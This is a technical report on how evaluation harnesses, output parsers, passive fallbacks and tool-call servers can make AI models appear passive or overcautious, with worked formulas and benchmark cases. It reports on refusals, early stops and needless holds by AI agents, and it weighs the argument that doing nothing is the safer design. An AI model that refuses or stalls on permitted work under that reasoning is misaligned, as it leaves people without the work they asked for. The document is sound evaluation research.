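# How evaluation harnesses and output parsers can make AI models look passive or overcautious, and how to detect it

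## From a model's text to a recorded action

A language model takes in text and produces text. To test one as a trader, a game player or an office assistant, researchers need software that describes the situation in words, reads the reply, carries out the decision and keeps the score. They call this software the evaluation harness, or harness. It includes the prompts, the tools the model may use, the rules for retrying after an error, the limits on time and length, the environment in which the model acts, and the scoring. The parser is the code in the harness that extracts an action or an answer from the model's output. The controller is the part of the harness that checks that the action is legal and carries it out.

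Published definitions of a harness differ in scope. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six interfaces: observation, context, control of retries and stopping, action, memory, and enforcement of permissions and budgets. It excludes the environment and the success criteria. A wider definition that includes both suits this report better, because an environment or a scoring rule can also hide an attempt to act.

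Evaluators use such tests to judge how well a model performs and how readily it acts. A model that keeps holding its shares, declines requests or stops early will look passive or overcautious in the results, and sometimes it is. In other cases, the parser failed to read an order the model gave, or the wording of the prompt made the model more cautious than it would be elsewhere.

The choice of harness can change a model's score substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Both scores measure ability, so the gap is not evidence about caution.

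### One turn, step by step

The Tiger game is a standard exercise in planning under uncertainty. A tiger sits behind one of two doors. On each turn the player may listen, open the left door or open the right door. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 percent of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) had a language model play this game over 20 turns, and they describe their harness in enough detail to trace a single turn.

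Suppose the player has listened twice and heard the tiger on the left both times. The chance that the tiger is on the left is then 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97 percent. Opening the right-hand door gains about 6.7 points on average and listening again loses 1 point, so a competent player opens the door.

The harness begins by putting the state of the game into a prompt. In Chattopadhayay and Halder's design, the prompt contains a fixed description of the game and the current probability of each state, but not the history of earlier turns. The trading prompt in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a test of agents that trade on the outcomes of events, lists cash, equity, time to settlement, the best available quotes and current positions. If the harness drops or garbles some of this information, the model may have no grounds to act, and the record will show inaction from a model that would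 have traded with complete information. The request can also fail before the model responds. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, point out that one provider's content filter may block a prompt that another provider accepts, and that evaluators cannot tell the resulting failure from incompetence. In a test that counts refusals, the block could be recorded as a refusal by the model.

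The next stage is the raw output, which is everything the model generates before any software trims, repairs or interprets it. This output may not contain an order. A length limit may cut the text off mid-reasoning, or the model may use up its tool calls looking things up. (A tool call is a structured request that the harness run a named function with given arguments.) *PredictionMarketBench* allows three rounds of tool calls per step and accepts a reply with no tool calls, so a turn without an order could come from a model that wanted no trade or from one that ran out of rounds before ordering one.

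The parser then has to find an action in the text. Chattopadhayay and Halder write this step as a function

ψ : X* → A ∪ {⊥}

where X* is the set of all possible texts, A is the set of legal actions, and ⊥ stands for "no action found". Their parser accepts a single line consisting of the word ACTION, a colon and the name of an action on the menu. Everything else becomes ⊥. A model that writes "I will open the right-hand door" has made its decision perfectly clear to a human reader and has still produced a parse failure. The authors call ⊥ the "abstain symbol", a name that invites exactly the wrong reading, since a model whose output maps to ⊥ may not have abstained from anything.

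How often this happens depends on how strict the parser is. Zhu and colleagues note that a stray comma in a tool call can count as a failure in one harness and go through in another. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) documents a case in which the model Qwen3-32B correctly picked the instruction file it needed for a task, but placed the command to load it inside a larger block of data, along with its reasoning and plan. The harness required the command on its own, so it never loaded the file. The software that serves the model can also cause tool calls to go missing in several other ways. A loose parser can make the opposite error, for instance by picking up the name of an action that the model mentioned only to reject it.

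Once the parser has extracted an action, the controller checks whether it is legal. This check matters more in trading than in the Tiger game, where all three actions are always legal. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, built a benchmark on Chinese shares in which the software rejects orders that exceed position limits, name a stock outside the permitted list, or sell shares too soon after purchase. A rejected order has the same effect on the portfolio as a decision to hold, so anyone who infers behaviour from the portfolio alone will count the rejection as restraint. The benchmark logs rejected orders, so they can be distinguished from decisions to hold.

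Designers make different choices about what happens after a failure. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of issue reports from agent software, describes how the same incorrect name in a model's output crashes some systems, while others return an error message as ordinary output and continue. Many test harnesses prompt the model again and substitute a fallback action if that fails. Chattopadhayay and Halder's harness prompts it once more, with random variation in the model's wording set to zero, and records "listen" if that fails. The Chinese share benchmark allows up to three retries and then records no trade.

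Both fallbacks are passive actions, meaning available choices that leave things as they are. This is reasonable, since opening a door at random in the Tiger game loses 45 points on average, and few people would want a harness to invent trades. But it also skews the errors in one direction, because every unreadable order that reaches the fallback adds a cautious-looking turn to the record.

Actions can also be lost during execution. In *CLQT*, a trading benchmark (Qu and Chen, 2026), a broker connection fault stopped six agents' trades after the agents had made their decisions. Qu and Chen reran the execution step from the stored decisions, which was possible because their log recorded decisions separately from trades.

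Chattopadhayay and Halder store the prompt, the full output, the result of parsing, the extracted action and any fallback, so a reader can tell whether the model chose "listen" or the harness substituted it. A log of only the executed action would show "listen" in both cases. The score contains even less information. A model whose every output is unreadable ends the 20 turns with −20 points, and so does a model that reads the rules and listens 20 times out of caution.

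### What counts as conservatism

Conservatism can serve as the name of a measured quantity, with no claim yet about its cause. It is the share of opportunities to act on which the record shows one of five things:

- a passive action, such as hold, wait, fold or no operation;
- a refusal, in which the model declines a request;
- an abstention, in which the model declines to commit to an answer;
- an early stop;
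- a missing tool call where the task called for one.

A turn belongs in the denominator of an inaction rate only if the model could have acted on it. The trading prompt in *LiveMACE* (2026), a test of agents in live markets, requires an explicit hold when a US stock cannot trade at that hour. Including those turns would raise the measured conservatism of every model in the test, even though the prompt required the holds.

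The rate of early stopping also varies with the harness. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports how often agents stopped before completing an investigation that the task required. DeepSeek-V4 did so in 35.4 percent of cases in the DSH harness and 25.7 percent in Inspect. GPT-5.6 did so in 29.7 percent of cases in Codex and 35.4 percent in Inspect. Because Inspect had the lower rate for one model and the higher rate for the other, no single correction for Inspect would work for both. An early stop may also reflect haste rather than caution.

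A high figure may reflect low ability. A model that cannot work out the odds may keep listening indefinitely in the Tiger game because it cannot tell when opening a door has become worthwhile. Formatting errors are also closer to a lack of ability than to caution. *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (2026), which examined failures of a small Qwen model, has a category for attempts where the intention was plausible but the environment could not execute what the model wrote, for example because an argument was missing. A model that cannot write a valid command has a real weakness, but it has not held back. The overall task score does not separate caution from inability either, since both can lead to a run that ends normally but fails. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of harnesses, measure valid completion separately from success because a run can end normally and deliver a usable result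 that fails the task.

Restraint may also be correct, so a benchmark that marked down every "listen" would penalize good play. After hearing the tiger only once, the player is 85 percent sure which door it is behind. Opening the other door would then lose 6.5 points on average, while listening again loses only 1. On immediate reward alone, opening beats listening only when the player is more than 90 percent sure which door is safe.

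In one setting of the Chinese share benchmark, the model Step-3.5-Flash received only the state of its account and a list of stocks, with no prices or other market data. It traded when the list showed real stock names, with a median return of −0.16 percent, but held cash and returned exactly zero when the list showed anonymous labels. Holding cash was the sensible choice without any information about the stocks, but an evaluator who simply counted passive turns would have recorded it as extreme conservatism.

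### Recording artefacts and induced caution

There are two kinds of misleading result. A recording artefact is a recorded behaviour that differs from what the model's raw output expressed, such as a hold in the log when the model wrote an order to buy. Induced caution is caution that the model does express, but because of a feature of the test's prompt or limits. In that case the log is accurate, and the error is in describing the result as the model's general disposition.

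A little arithmetic shows how an artefact inflates the measure. Let f be the share of opportunities on which the harness substitutes a passive fallback, and let q be the share of the remaining opportunities on which the model itself chose to be passive. If nothing else intervenes, the recorded conservatism is

c = f + (1 − f)q

If f is 20 percent and q is 10 percent (both invented figures), the recorded rate of passivity is 28 percent, nearly three times the rate among outputs the harness could read. The formula does not identify the intended action on the unreadable turns. Some of those outputs may have been garbled attempts to wait, in which case the fallback recorded the right action. Such turns are parse failures but not recording artefacts in the sense used here, so somebody has to read the outputs before subtracting f.

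Detecting induced caution requires a different comparison, between the same model's behaviour under one prompt and under another. If the model waits under both prompts, in other harnesses and with looser limits, it becomes reasonable to attribute the caution to the model. This is a matter of degree, because nobody can try every prompt. In a further check by Zhu and colleagues on the Chinese share benchmark, Step-3.5-Flash looked cautious in only one of two conditions. It recommended increasing a position when it could see the stock's real identifier, but declined to trade in all 25 test cells when the harness hid the identifiers and supplied the same numbers.

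### A log line that reads "no operation"

Consider a log with a single entry for some turn, "no operation". At least three different histories could lie behind it.

The model may have chosen to wait. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of agent actions that conflict with the information in front of the agent, gives an example from a simulated office. After sending a colleague a question, an agent wrote that it would now wait for a response and issued noop(2000), a no-operation command, although the reply was already on the screen. The log entry matches the raw output, so the wait is not a recording artefact. The harness does not explain the oversight either, since the benchmark gives each model the same frozen record of the situation and only some of the weaker models missed the reply. The benchmark scores the wait as a failure. The agent had overlooked the reply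 rather than weighed a risk and held back, so a count of passive actions would misclassify an error of observation as conservatism.

The model's order may instead have been unreadable. Chattopadhayay and Halder also tested their agent on a network-security task, in which it could scan, attack or repair machines. Their fallback for that task is an action called "no-op-scan". If an agent decided to repair a machine but worded the command wrongly twice, the list of executed actions would show it doing nothing. Fallbacks also account for 17 recorded "hold" rounds in Qu and Chen's trading benchmark. Those rounds came from two models that also traded on several days in between.

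The prompt may also make a model look passive. *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live trading benchmark, defines "Hold" for its agents as a sign of "market uncertainty or equilibrium". Markets are nearly always uncertain, so a model that follows this definition nearly always has a reason to hold. The *LiveMACE* prompt, by contrast, reserves "hold" for cases in which waiting, deferring or keeping the current position is the best action. A model with the same view of the market could hold often under the first wording and rarely under the second, although neither benchmark compared the two wordings.

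An evaluator can identify the unreadable order from the raw output alone, because the text contains an attempt to repair or to buy that is missing from the log. Comparing the output with what was on the screen may also expose the missed reply. But the evaluator often can't tell from the output whether the prompt's definition caused a hold or the model would have held anyway, since in both cases the model writes "hold" and gives uncertainty as its reason. To find out, the evaluator has to change the prompt's wording and run the turn again.

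## How a failed parse becomes a decision to do nothing

In a trading or game evaluation, the environment moves on even when the harness can't read the model's output, so the harness needs a rule for what to do on turns without a valid action. It logs the substitute action in the same record as the model's own choices. This hardly matters when failures are rare, but when they are common, the rule can determine whether the model looks bold or timid.

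### What harnesses do after a failure

Many harnesses substitute a passive action when they can't parse a model's reply. The Tiger game and the benchmark on Chinese shares both do this once their retries run out. In the board game Diplomacy, the rules make a unit hold its position if it has no valid order. A passive action is easy to program because it needs no target, price or quantity, and it seldom has a dramatic effect.

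The passive choice can depend on the situation. In poker, folding gives up the hand, while checking keeps the player in at no cost but is allowed only when there is no bet to match. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness in which ordinary code analyses the cards and the betting, narrows the legal moves to those that make strategic sense, and lets the model choose among them. A validator then ensures that the final action is legal. When a parse fails, a harness built this way can fall back on the most conservative move left on its list. This is better than an automatic fold because the list already reflects the strength of the hand. If the harness needs the fallback in fewer than one hand in a thousand, it can change the share of hands played passively by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

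In a design like this, the restriction on the model's options probably deserves more attention than the fallback. Li and colleagues give the model a budget that the opponent's large bets use up, and the remaining budget limits which moves the model may choose. A fold may therefore result as much from the tables the poker experts wrote as from the model's judgement.

The default action need not be passive. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had language models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on networks of about 600 players, and compared the results with an earlier experiment on people. In each round a player chose GREEN (cooperate) or BROWN (defect), with colours used to make the models less likely to recognise the game. Two neighbours who both chose GREEN earned 7 points each. A BROWN player earned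 10 points from a GREEN neighbour, who got nothing, and two BROWN players earned nothing from each other. If the code failed ten times to get a usable answer, it entered GREEN, which the researchers call a "safe default response".

Defaulting to GREEN lets the run continue, but GREEN is also a substantive move in the game. Every default would raise the measured rate of cooperation and give 10 points to any neighbour who had chosen BROWN. It would also appear as a cooperative choice in the neighbours' next prompts, and they might respond to it. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that formatting errors were more frequent in the first round than later. Defaults would therefore raise cooperation most at the start and exaggerate the decline that followed, and an early decline is one of the human patterns the study looks for. This problem does not affect the main results, because the model behind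 them, a version of Llama 4, produced no parse failures. It is more likely to affect the study's opening comparison of nine models.

After a failed parse, a harness can also pick a legal action at random. This reduces the bias towards passivity wherever most legal actions are active ones, but it records moves the model didn't choose. In the Tiger game, it would open a door two times out of three. Unreported random moves could also make a model look more human than it is. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues deliberately replaced a fifth of their model players with players that chose at random, the correlation with the human results on one network rose from 0.62 to 0.74. A harness's random moves would be scattered across all the players, so the effect would not be exactly the same.

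Most harnesses retry a failed parse before substituting an action. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played a two-player war game in which each turn had to follow a strict format. The harness allowed three attempts at each player's half of a turn. Across 54 matches, 108 half-turns needed at least one retry, and all but two recovered within the three attempts. For those two, the harness paused the match and later reran the half-turn from scratch, so no failure was turned into a wait. The saved replays omit these pauses, so someone reading only the replays would not know about them.

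Retries help in trading as well. In a year-long simulation, Qu and Chen found that failed outputs from a small Gemini model caused the harness to use its fallback in about 16 percent of rounds. Raising the retry limit from one to three brought this close to zero. They still counted the failed attempts against the model's reliability score, so the extra retries did not hide the weakness.

A retry can change the decision, though. After the parser rejects its buy order twice, a model may settle for "hold" because "hold" is easier to format. The log would then match the model's last output but not its original decision, so it is worth storing every attempt. A retry can also change the resources available to the model. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes an automated trading system that reviews its own day each night, with a default limit of 12 rounds of tool calls. If the review's report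 fails to parse, the model gets one corrective turn, which shares that limit. An early draft of the code gave the corrective turn a fresh limit, so a badly formatted report doubled the number of rounds available in the session. In a benchmark, the same bug would have given the models with the worst formatting the most rounds to investigate.

Another option is to score the whole episode zero, but what a zero means depends on the scale. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 24 games that mix cooperation with conflict, and its behavioural statistics can include payoff, cooperation rate and retaliation rate. A payoff of zero would usually suggest poor play, while a cooperation rate of zero would suggest constant defection and a retaliation rate of zero would suggest endless patience. None of these descriptions would fit a model that wrote a sensible move but left out a bracket.

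Finally, the evaluator can exclude the failed turns, but the remaining turns may be unrepresentative. Qu and Chen report an extreme case from their simulation of 26 fortnightly rounds. In one of the benchmark's two set-ups, the model Qwen3-235b kept calling the same analysis tools until it had filled its context window. When the harness then required a final answer, the model returned nothing and the round was lost. The run they present completed only 5 of the 26 rounds. Its Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) on those five was 9.82, while the best score among the reliable configurations was 3.21. In the other set-up, the same model completed all its rounds in five separate runs and averaged 1.20. Qu and Chen rightly attribute the 9.82 to which rounds were completed.

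### How large the bias can be

Let p be the share of turns on which the model intends a passive action. Let g be the failure rate on the other turns, when the model intends to act. With a passive fallback, the record shows a passive action whenever the model meant to be passive, and also whenever it meant to act and the harness could not use the order. The recorded passive rate is therefore

c = p + (1 − p)g

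Suppose p is 10 percent and g is 20 percent. In 1,000 turns, the model chooses to wait 100 times and to act 900 times. The harness fails to parse 180 of the 900 orders and records a passive action for each, so the log contains 280 passive turns, or 28 percent. Failures on the other 100 turns don't change the count, because the harness records a garbled "wait" as a "wait" anyway.

This formula starts from what the model intended, while the earlier one, c = f + (1 − f)q, starts from the log. Both give the same result on the same data. Here f is 18 percent, since 180 of the 1,000 turns fell back, and q is 12.2 percent, since 100 of the 820 readable turns were passive.

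The figure of 12.2 percent is also what the evaluator gets by dropping the failed turns, and it is still too high. Exclusion removes 180 attempts to act and no attempts to wait, so waiting takes up a larger share of what is left. In general, if passive outputs fail at a rate h, exclusion gives

q = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

This equals p only when h and g are equal (leaving aside models that always wait or always act). It can also be too low. A model might explain at length why it is waiting and hit the length limit before stating its choice. If 40 percent of passive outputs failed this way and g stayed at 20 percent, exclusion would give 7.7 percent.

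The table applies several designs to the same 1,000 turns, on the assumption that passive outputs always parse.

| What the harness does with an unreadable order | Recorded passive rate | Actions the model did not choose |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes a passive action | 28.0% | 180 passive |
| Picks at random from three legal actions, one of them passive | 16.0% | about 60 passive, 120 active |
| Allows two retries, then substitutes a passive action | 10.7% | about 7 passive |
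| Drops the turn | 12.2% | none |
| Substitutes a fixed active action | 10.0% | 180 active |

The retry row is optimistic because it assumes that each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of failing, so that only 0.8 percent of orders fail three times. A model that has misunderstood the format will repeat its mistake, particularly if the harness removes random variation on the retry, as Chattopadhayay and Halder's does. The last row is probably the worst record of the five, even though its passive rate is exactly right, because 180 of its 900 active turns are invented.

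With a passive fallback, the recorded passive rate exceeds the true rate by (1 − p)g, so for a given failure rate the bias is largest for the models that try to act most often. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model intends to be passive on 10 percent of turns and fails on 30 percent of its orders, while another intends to be passive on 30 percent of turns and fails on 5 percent of its orders. Their recorded passive rates are 37 percent and 33.5 percent, so the first model looks more cautious even though it tries to wait only a third as often.

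### Why orders to act fail more often

Passive outputs don't always parse, but there are good reasons to expect active orders to fail more often. An order to buy needs a share, a quantity and perhaps a price, while an order to hold may need only the word "hold". If a model has an independent 3 percent chance of getting each field wrong, a one-field order fails 3 percent of the time and a five-field order about 14 percent. A related problem occurred in Qu and Chen's simulation, where small models sometimes returned a list of portfolio adjustments that included empty entries. The software rejected the output until the researchers changed the parser to drop the empty entries and keep the valid ones. A model that makes no adjustments can return an empty list, which has no entries to get wrong.

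Active orders can also be readable but illegal. Ricci's war game gives unusually clear evidence of this because its harness handles illegal orders separately from unreadable ones. Players compete on a 13-by-7 board and see only the cells near their own units and buildings. Each turn, a model may issue up to three orders to produce units, move, attack, build, launch a nuclear weapon or wait. The harness retries outputs it cannot read, but it discards illegal orders, and each one uses up one of the model's three slots.

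The harness rejected 295 of the models' 5,258 actions, or 5.6 percent. In 101 cases the action referred to a cell the player could not see. In 55 it named a unit that did not exist or that the player did not own, in 35 the target cell already had a building, and in 22 the move exceeded the unit's range. The remaining reasons include blocked paths, occupied destinations, missing targets and lack of money.

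A wait involves no cell, unit or target, so it is unlikely to break any of these rules. Only the 14 rejections with an unknown action type and the 7 that Ricci groups as "other" could have been failed attempts to wait. At least 274 of the 295 rejections, or 93 percent, were therefore attempts to do something.

In the same data, a passive fallback could have made the models appear to wait up to about five times as often as they did. They chose to wait 73 times, or on 1.4 percent of actions. If the harness had logged a wait in place of each rejected action, the count would have risen to as many as 368, or 7.0 percent. As with the rejected share orders, only the log shows whether an action was discarded or the model chose to wait. The harness also lists the failed actions in the model's next turn, so the model has a chance to correct itself.

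The distortion would have differed across models. The harness rejected 1.1 percent of actions by Gemini Pro 3.1 and 8.6 percent of those by Grok 4.3. If it had recorded the rejected actions as waits, Grok would have looked considerably more hesitant than Gemini for reasons unrelated to caution. Ricci attributes about 58 percent of all rejections to errors in tracking the hidden board, such as an attack on an enemy that had already left the cell. Clean formatting does not prevent rejections. Grok never needed a retry but had the highest rate of illegal actions of the 15 models. Each model played only 3 to 15 matches against an uneven mix of opponents, so the individual rates are rough.

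These numbers concern legality, not how much more often an active order fails to parse than a passive one. To measure g and h for a particular harness, an evaluator has to read the outputs that failed in that harness.

### Seventeen holds in a trading benchmark

In one set-up of Qu and Chen's trading benchmark, a passive fallback accounted for nearly half of two models' recorded decisions, and the researchers then repaired the harness partway through the test. The test used a broker's paper-trading account, where orders follow real market prices but no money changes hands. It ran from 15 June to 10 July 2026 and covered 18 valid trading days. The six models tested were claude-sonnet-4.6, gemini-3.5-flash, gpt-5.4-mini, minimax-m3, qwen3.7-plus and deepseek-v4-pro. Each started with a $1 million portfolio and decided once a day how to rebalance it.

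Each of the six models ran in two scaffolds (arrangements of roles, prompts and tools around the model), which produced twelve separate portfolios. In structured mode, the model followed a fixed procedure and filled six roles, including analyst, portfolio manager and risk officer, each with a limited set of tools. In autonomous mode, a single agent had all the tools and could decide which to call, in what order and how often. It also had a written mandate, a list of constraints and a required answer format.

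Gemini-3.5-flash held on 9 days and minimax-m3 on 8, all in autonomous mode. Both models traded when a procedure guided them but often held when they had to decide on their own, so someone who saw only the trades could easily have concluded that responsibility made them timid.

The causes were more mundane. In some rounds the agent used all its allowed tool turns on research before writing an allocation. In others it wrote an allocation that did not match the schema, the list of fields and data types the harness requires. The second cause fits minimax-m3's wider record, since its output failed to parse at least once in 9 of the 18 rounds in one mode and 7 in the other. In both cases the harness recorded a hold without raising an alert.

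The two causes leave different evidence. If an allocation is in the wrong format, a person can still read it and see what the model chose to buy or sell. An agent that runs out of tool turns hasn't written a decision, so the hold in the log comes from the harness, though the model might have chosen to hold anyway.

Qu and Chen repaired the autonomous mode for the 2 July session, the thirteenth valid day. The new code converted badly structured output into the required format, retried failed decisions and reported them openly. Over the 12 valid days before the repair, the two models recorded 17 holds in 24 model-days. They recorded none in the 12 model-days after it.

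If each model-day after the repair had still had a 17 in 24 chance of a hold, and if the days were independent, the probability of no holds in 12 model-days would be less than one in a million. The days were not really independent, since the same models were trading the same portfolios in the same market, but the drop is still too large for chance to be a good explanation.

It is harder to say which change was responsible. The researchers introduced the schema conversion and the retries together, so their effects can't be separated. On the same day, they also gave the risk officer the actual numbers for the portfolio's limits and fed earlier lessons and history back to the agents. The extra history could have encouraged an agent to trade. The comparison also covers only two models. No group kept running the old code in parallel, so a change in the market may also have contributed. Given the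 known faults, the repaired failure handling is still the most likely explanation.

Minimax-m3's output also failed to parse in structured mode, yet it kept trading, probably because the model wasn't the only source of decisions. In that mode, a conventional optimizer with no language model in it first proposed a portfolio, and the model, acting as portfolio manager, then suggested adjustments. If the adjustments were unreadable, the harness could still trade on the optimizer's proposal. Qu and Chen call these "optimizer-fallback" rounds in their year-long simulation. The same weakness in the same model could therefore look like inaction in one mode and normal activity in the other. The activity is no better evidence about the model than the inaction, since the optimizer chose the portfolio in those rounds.

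Artificial holds can distort other measures as well. One part of the benchmark's score for composure asks how strongly a model's trading responds to volatility. It is calculated as

s = b / (b + m)

where b is the amount by which turnover rises with market volatility, never less than zero, and m is the median turnover. A higher s means a more excitable trader. If a model records a hold on more than half of its days, m is zero and s takes its maximum value of 1 for any positive b. A string of fallback holds could thus make a model look passive by one measure and jumpy by another. Gemini-3.5-flash and minimax-m3 did have the lowest composure scores in the live test. They had them in both modes, though, so the holds in autonomous mode cannot be the whole explanation.

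### When doing nothing is the safe choice

A serious objection to treating passive fallbacks as a fault is that a system that trades real money or runs a real machine should not guess what an unreadable order meant. If it wrongly does nothing, it may miss an opportunity, but a wrong order can cause an irreversible loss. On this view, a test harness with a passive fallback measures the system as a sensible company would deploy it.

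Zhang and Li's trading system, AllPath, follows a strict version of the principle. When the software cannot parse the model's analysis, it passes the case to a human and never executes an order by default. The system has run since August 2026 on a paper-trading account, where ordinary code checks prices against written rules and language models handle analysis, conversation and the nightly review. Zhang and Li describe the experience of one operator, who is also an author, over seven and a half weeks without real money at stake, so their report illustrates a careful design but does not establish how much safer it is.

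If the system passes a case to a person, someone will eventually decide, but until then the effect on the portfolio is the same as with a passive fallback. The operator's first six decisions on strategy changes the system proposed took a median of 8.8 hours, and one took 80.7 hours because of a weekend. A benchmark with no one to answer would have to record such cases as pending to avoid treating them as holds.

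Doing nothing can also be unsafe. If the unreadable output was an order to sell a falling share, a hold lets the loss grow. AllPath's risk limits allow for this. They cap the value of most orders, but the cap never blocks an order to close an option position, because the designers considered a check that traps the operator in a position to be a hazard itself. Inaction can also easily go unnoticed. At one stage, all four live strategies sat in draft status for days. The system was not monitoring them, and their stop-losses, the rules that sell a share once it falls to a set price, were inactive, yet every page displayed the strategies as normal. Zhang and Li report that the operator found the problem by hand, and that the interface now shows a permanent "not monitored" label on any strategy in that state.

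The objection is still right for many deployed systems, but accepting it doesn't require a misleading record. The harness can carry out the safe action as long as the log attributes it to the harness and not the model, as Chattopadhayay and Halder's log already does. The log should also give the reason for the substitution. Even the GREEN default partly meets this standard, because the code puts an error message in the field where the model's reasoning would normally go. Anyone who reads that field can tell the substituted choices from the model's own.

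With such a log, the 1,000 turns in the example divide into 100 holds that the model chose, 180 that the harness substituted and 720 actions. A company deciding whether to install the complete system has good reason to care about the combined 28 percent, since that is how often the system will do nothing. A researcher comparing how cautious models are needs the 100 and the 180 separately, and has to read the 180 outputs to learn what the model was trying to do. If the log records all 280 holds identically, the researcher can put bounds on the model's true hold rate but cannot recover it.

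The marks also have to reflect what happened, not just what the harness attempted. In one incident that Zhang and Li describe, the broker's server reported that the request had succeeded but returned no order number. AllPath's journal recorded the orders as submitted. Five rules that could each fire only once had fired for trades that never existed, and the operator discovered this only by reading the journal. The software now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

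## Tool calls that the model made and the harness missed

In the trading and game tests described so far, the harness parsed the model's text itself. With tool calls, the serving stack (the software that runs a model and formats its input and output) usually does part of the parsing before the harness receives anything. If the serving stack loses a tool call, the harness receives what looks like an ordinary reply from a model that decided not to use a tool, so it has nothing malformed to retry or reject.

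### From tool description to structured call

To offer a model tools, the harness sends the server a request containing the conversation so far and a list of tools, usually in a field named "tools". The list gives each tool's name, purpose and arguments. A language model reads a single stream of text, so the server has to write this list into the prompt. It uses a chat template, which lays out the conversation in the format that particular model learned in training. The template also adds special tokens, which mark, for example, where the user's message ends.

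The model then writes its call as text. Depending on its training, it may put the call between special tokens, write it as JSON (a common format for structured data) or use something closer to a line of code. The server's tool-call parser searches the output for one pattern. If it finds a match, it moves the call into a structured field of the response. Everything else stays in the plain-text field, which many harnesses never check for tool calls. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, point out that both conversions happen outside the model's weights, so the same model can appear to call a tool on one server and not on another.

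Suppose an agent has to refund a customer's order, and its first step is to look the order up. The model writes

`{"name": "look_up_order", "arguments": {"order_id": 4417}}`

The tool and the argument are both correct, but the model put the line in a code block, and this server's parser extracts only calls between two special tokens. The server therefore returns the JSON in the text field, with an empty list of tool calls and a code showing that the model finished normally. The harness treats any reply without a tool call as the agent's final answer, so it ends the episode after one turn. The scorer finds no refund and marks the task as failed. The log shows an agent that stopped early and never used a tool. Both count as conservatism, although the model made the call that the task required.

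### Requests that the server refused

Tang and Zheng measured how often small models running on an ordinary computer produce a valid tool call, and found that the result depended heavily on the server. Their main server was Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Ollama stores a flag for each model showing whether its template supports tools, and checks this flag before running the model.

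In Ollama 0.30.8, this led to three outcomes. Ollama accepted the request for all five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and returned their calls as plain text. It accepted the request for Llama-3.2-3B and returned calls in the structured field. For Phi-3-mini and two sizes of Gemma 3, it rejected the request with the message "does not support tools", so those models generated nothing.

The harness made this hard to notice. After a rejection it retried, then stopped and saved a generic error message in the transcript as though the model had written it, without recording the type of error. A script that counts tool calls in each turn would find text but no call, and would report that Phi-3 and Gemma 3 called tools 0 percent of the time, although every one of their turns under the default request was a rejection. In the notation used earlier, f is 100 percent and q is undefined because there are no outputs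 to calculate it from. Tang and Zheng separated the rejections from real replies by searching for the exact wording of the error message. They tested only one harness, and they note that some benchmarks already record empty replies and server errors separately.

They also sent the same request to other servers. llama.cpp, running the same weight files as Ollama, accepted it for Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma and returned text, so the rejections came from Ollama's policy. They tried Qwen-0.5B and Phi-3 on both SGLang and vLLM. SGLang accepted the request but left the output in the text field unless they chose a parser at launch. vLLM refused the request until they turned on tool calling and named a parser.

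Once they had done this, vLLM accepted the request but still reported no tool calls from either model. Qwen-0.5B had written its call as JSON in a code block, as in the refund example, and the parser did not extract it. Phi-3 had written ordinary prose with no tool call in it.

Ollama also rejected requests on a second programming task and on problems from HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark. This was expected, because Ollama rejects these requests before it processes the prompt. The list of affected models could still change with any new release.

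### Describing the tools in the prompt

Tang and Zheng then compared three ways of offering the tools. The first was the default request. The second added a plain-text list of the tools to that request's prompt, with the permitted names and an exact JSON format for calls. The third dropped the "tools" field and used only the text list, and the harness extracted calls from the model's text. Each model attempted eight instances of a task that required several tool calls.

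The table gives the share of turns with a valid call to a listed tool, averaged over the eight instances. It leaves out turns where the model returned nothing.

| Model | Default request | Default plus text list | Text list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0% | 35% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 38% | 58% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 23% | 82% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 59% | 89% | 91% |
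| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60% | 80% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 82% | 44% |
| Phi-3-mini | rejected | – | 38% |
| Gemma-3-4B | rejected | – | 100% |
| Gemma-3-270m | rejected | – | 38% |

The text list raised the score of every model that Ollama accepted, so the low scores under the default request understated what these models could do. Those low scores are a different problem from the rejections, because here the models did run. The averages do not show how many failed turns contained an attempted call. Some models may have written calls in a form the harness could not read, and others may have invented tool names, which the list of permitted names would discourage.

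Llama-3.2 did worse when the "tools" field was missing. Tang and Zheng attribute this to the text-only method discarding the format the model was trained to use for tool calls. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Llama's score of 12 percent on the second task with the text list alone came from only five turns, and on HumanEval it produced a valid call for all six problems. The choice of method still matters when comparing models. Llama and the largest Qwen both scored 60 percent under the default request but were 48 points apart with the text list alone.

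Gemma-3-4B's perfect score also needs careful interpretation because it excludes turns in which the model failed to respond. The model typically made one valid call and then failed to respond. These failures made up half of its turns, so including them would halve the score.

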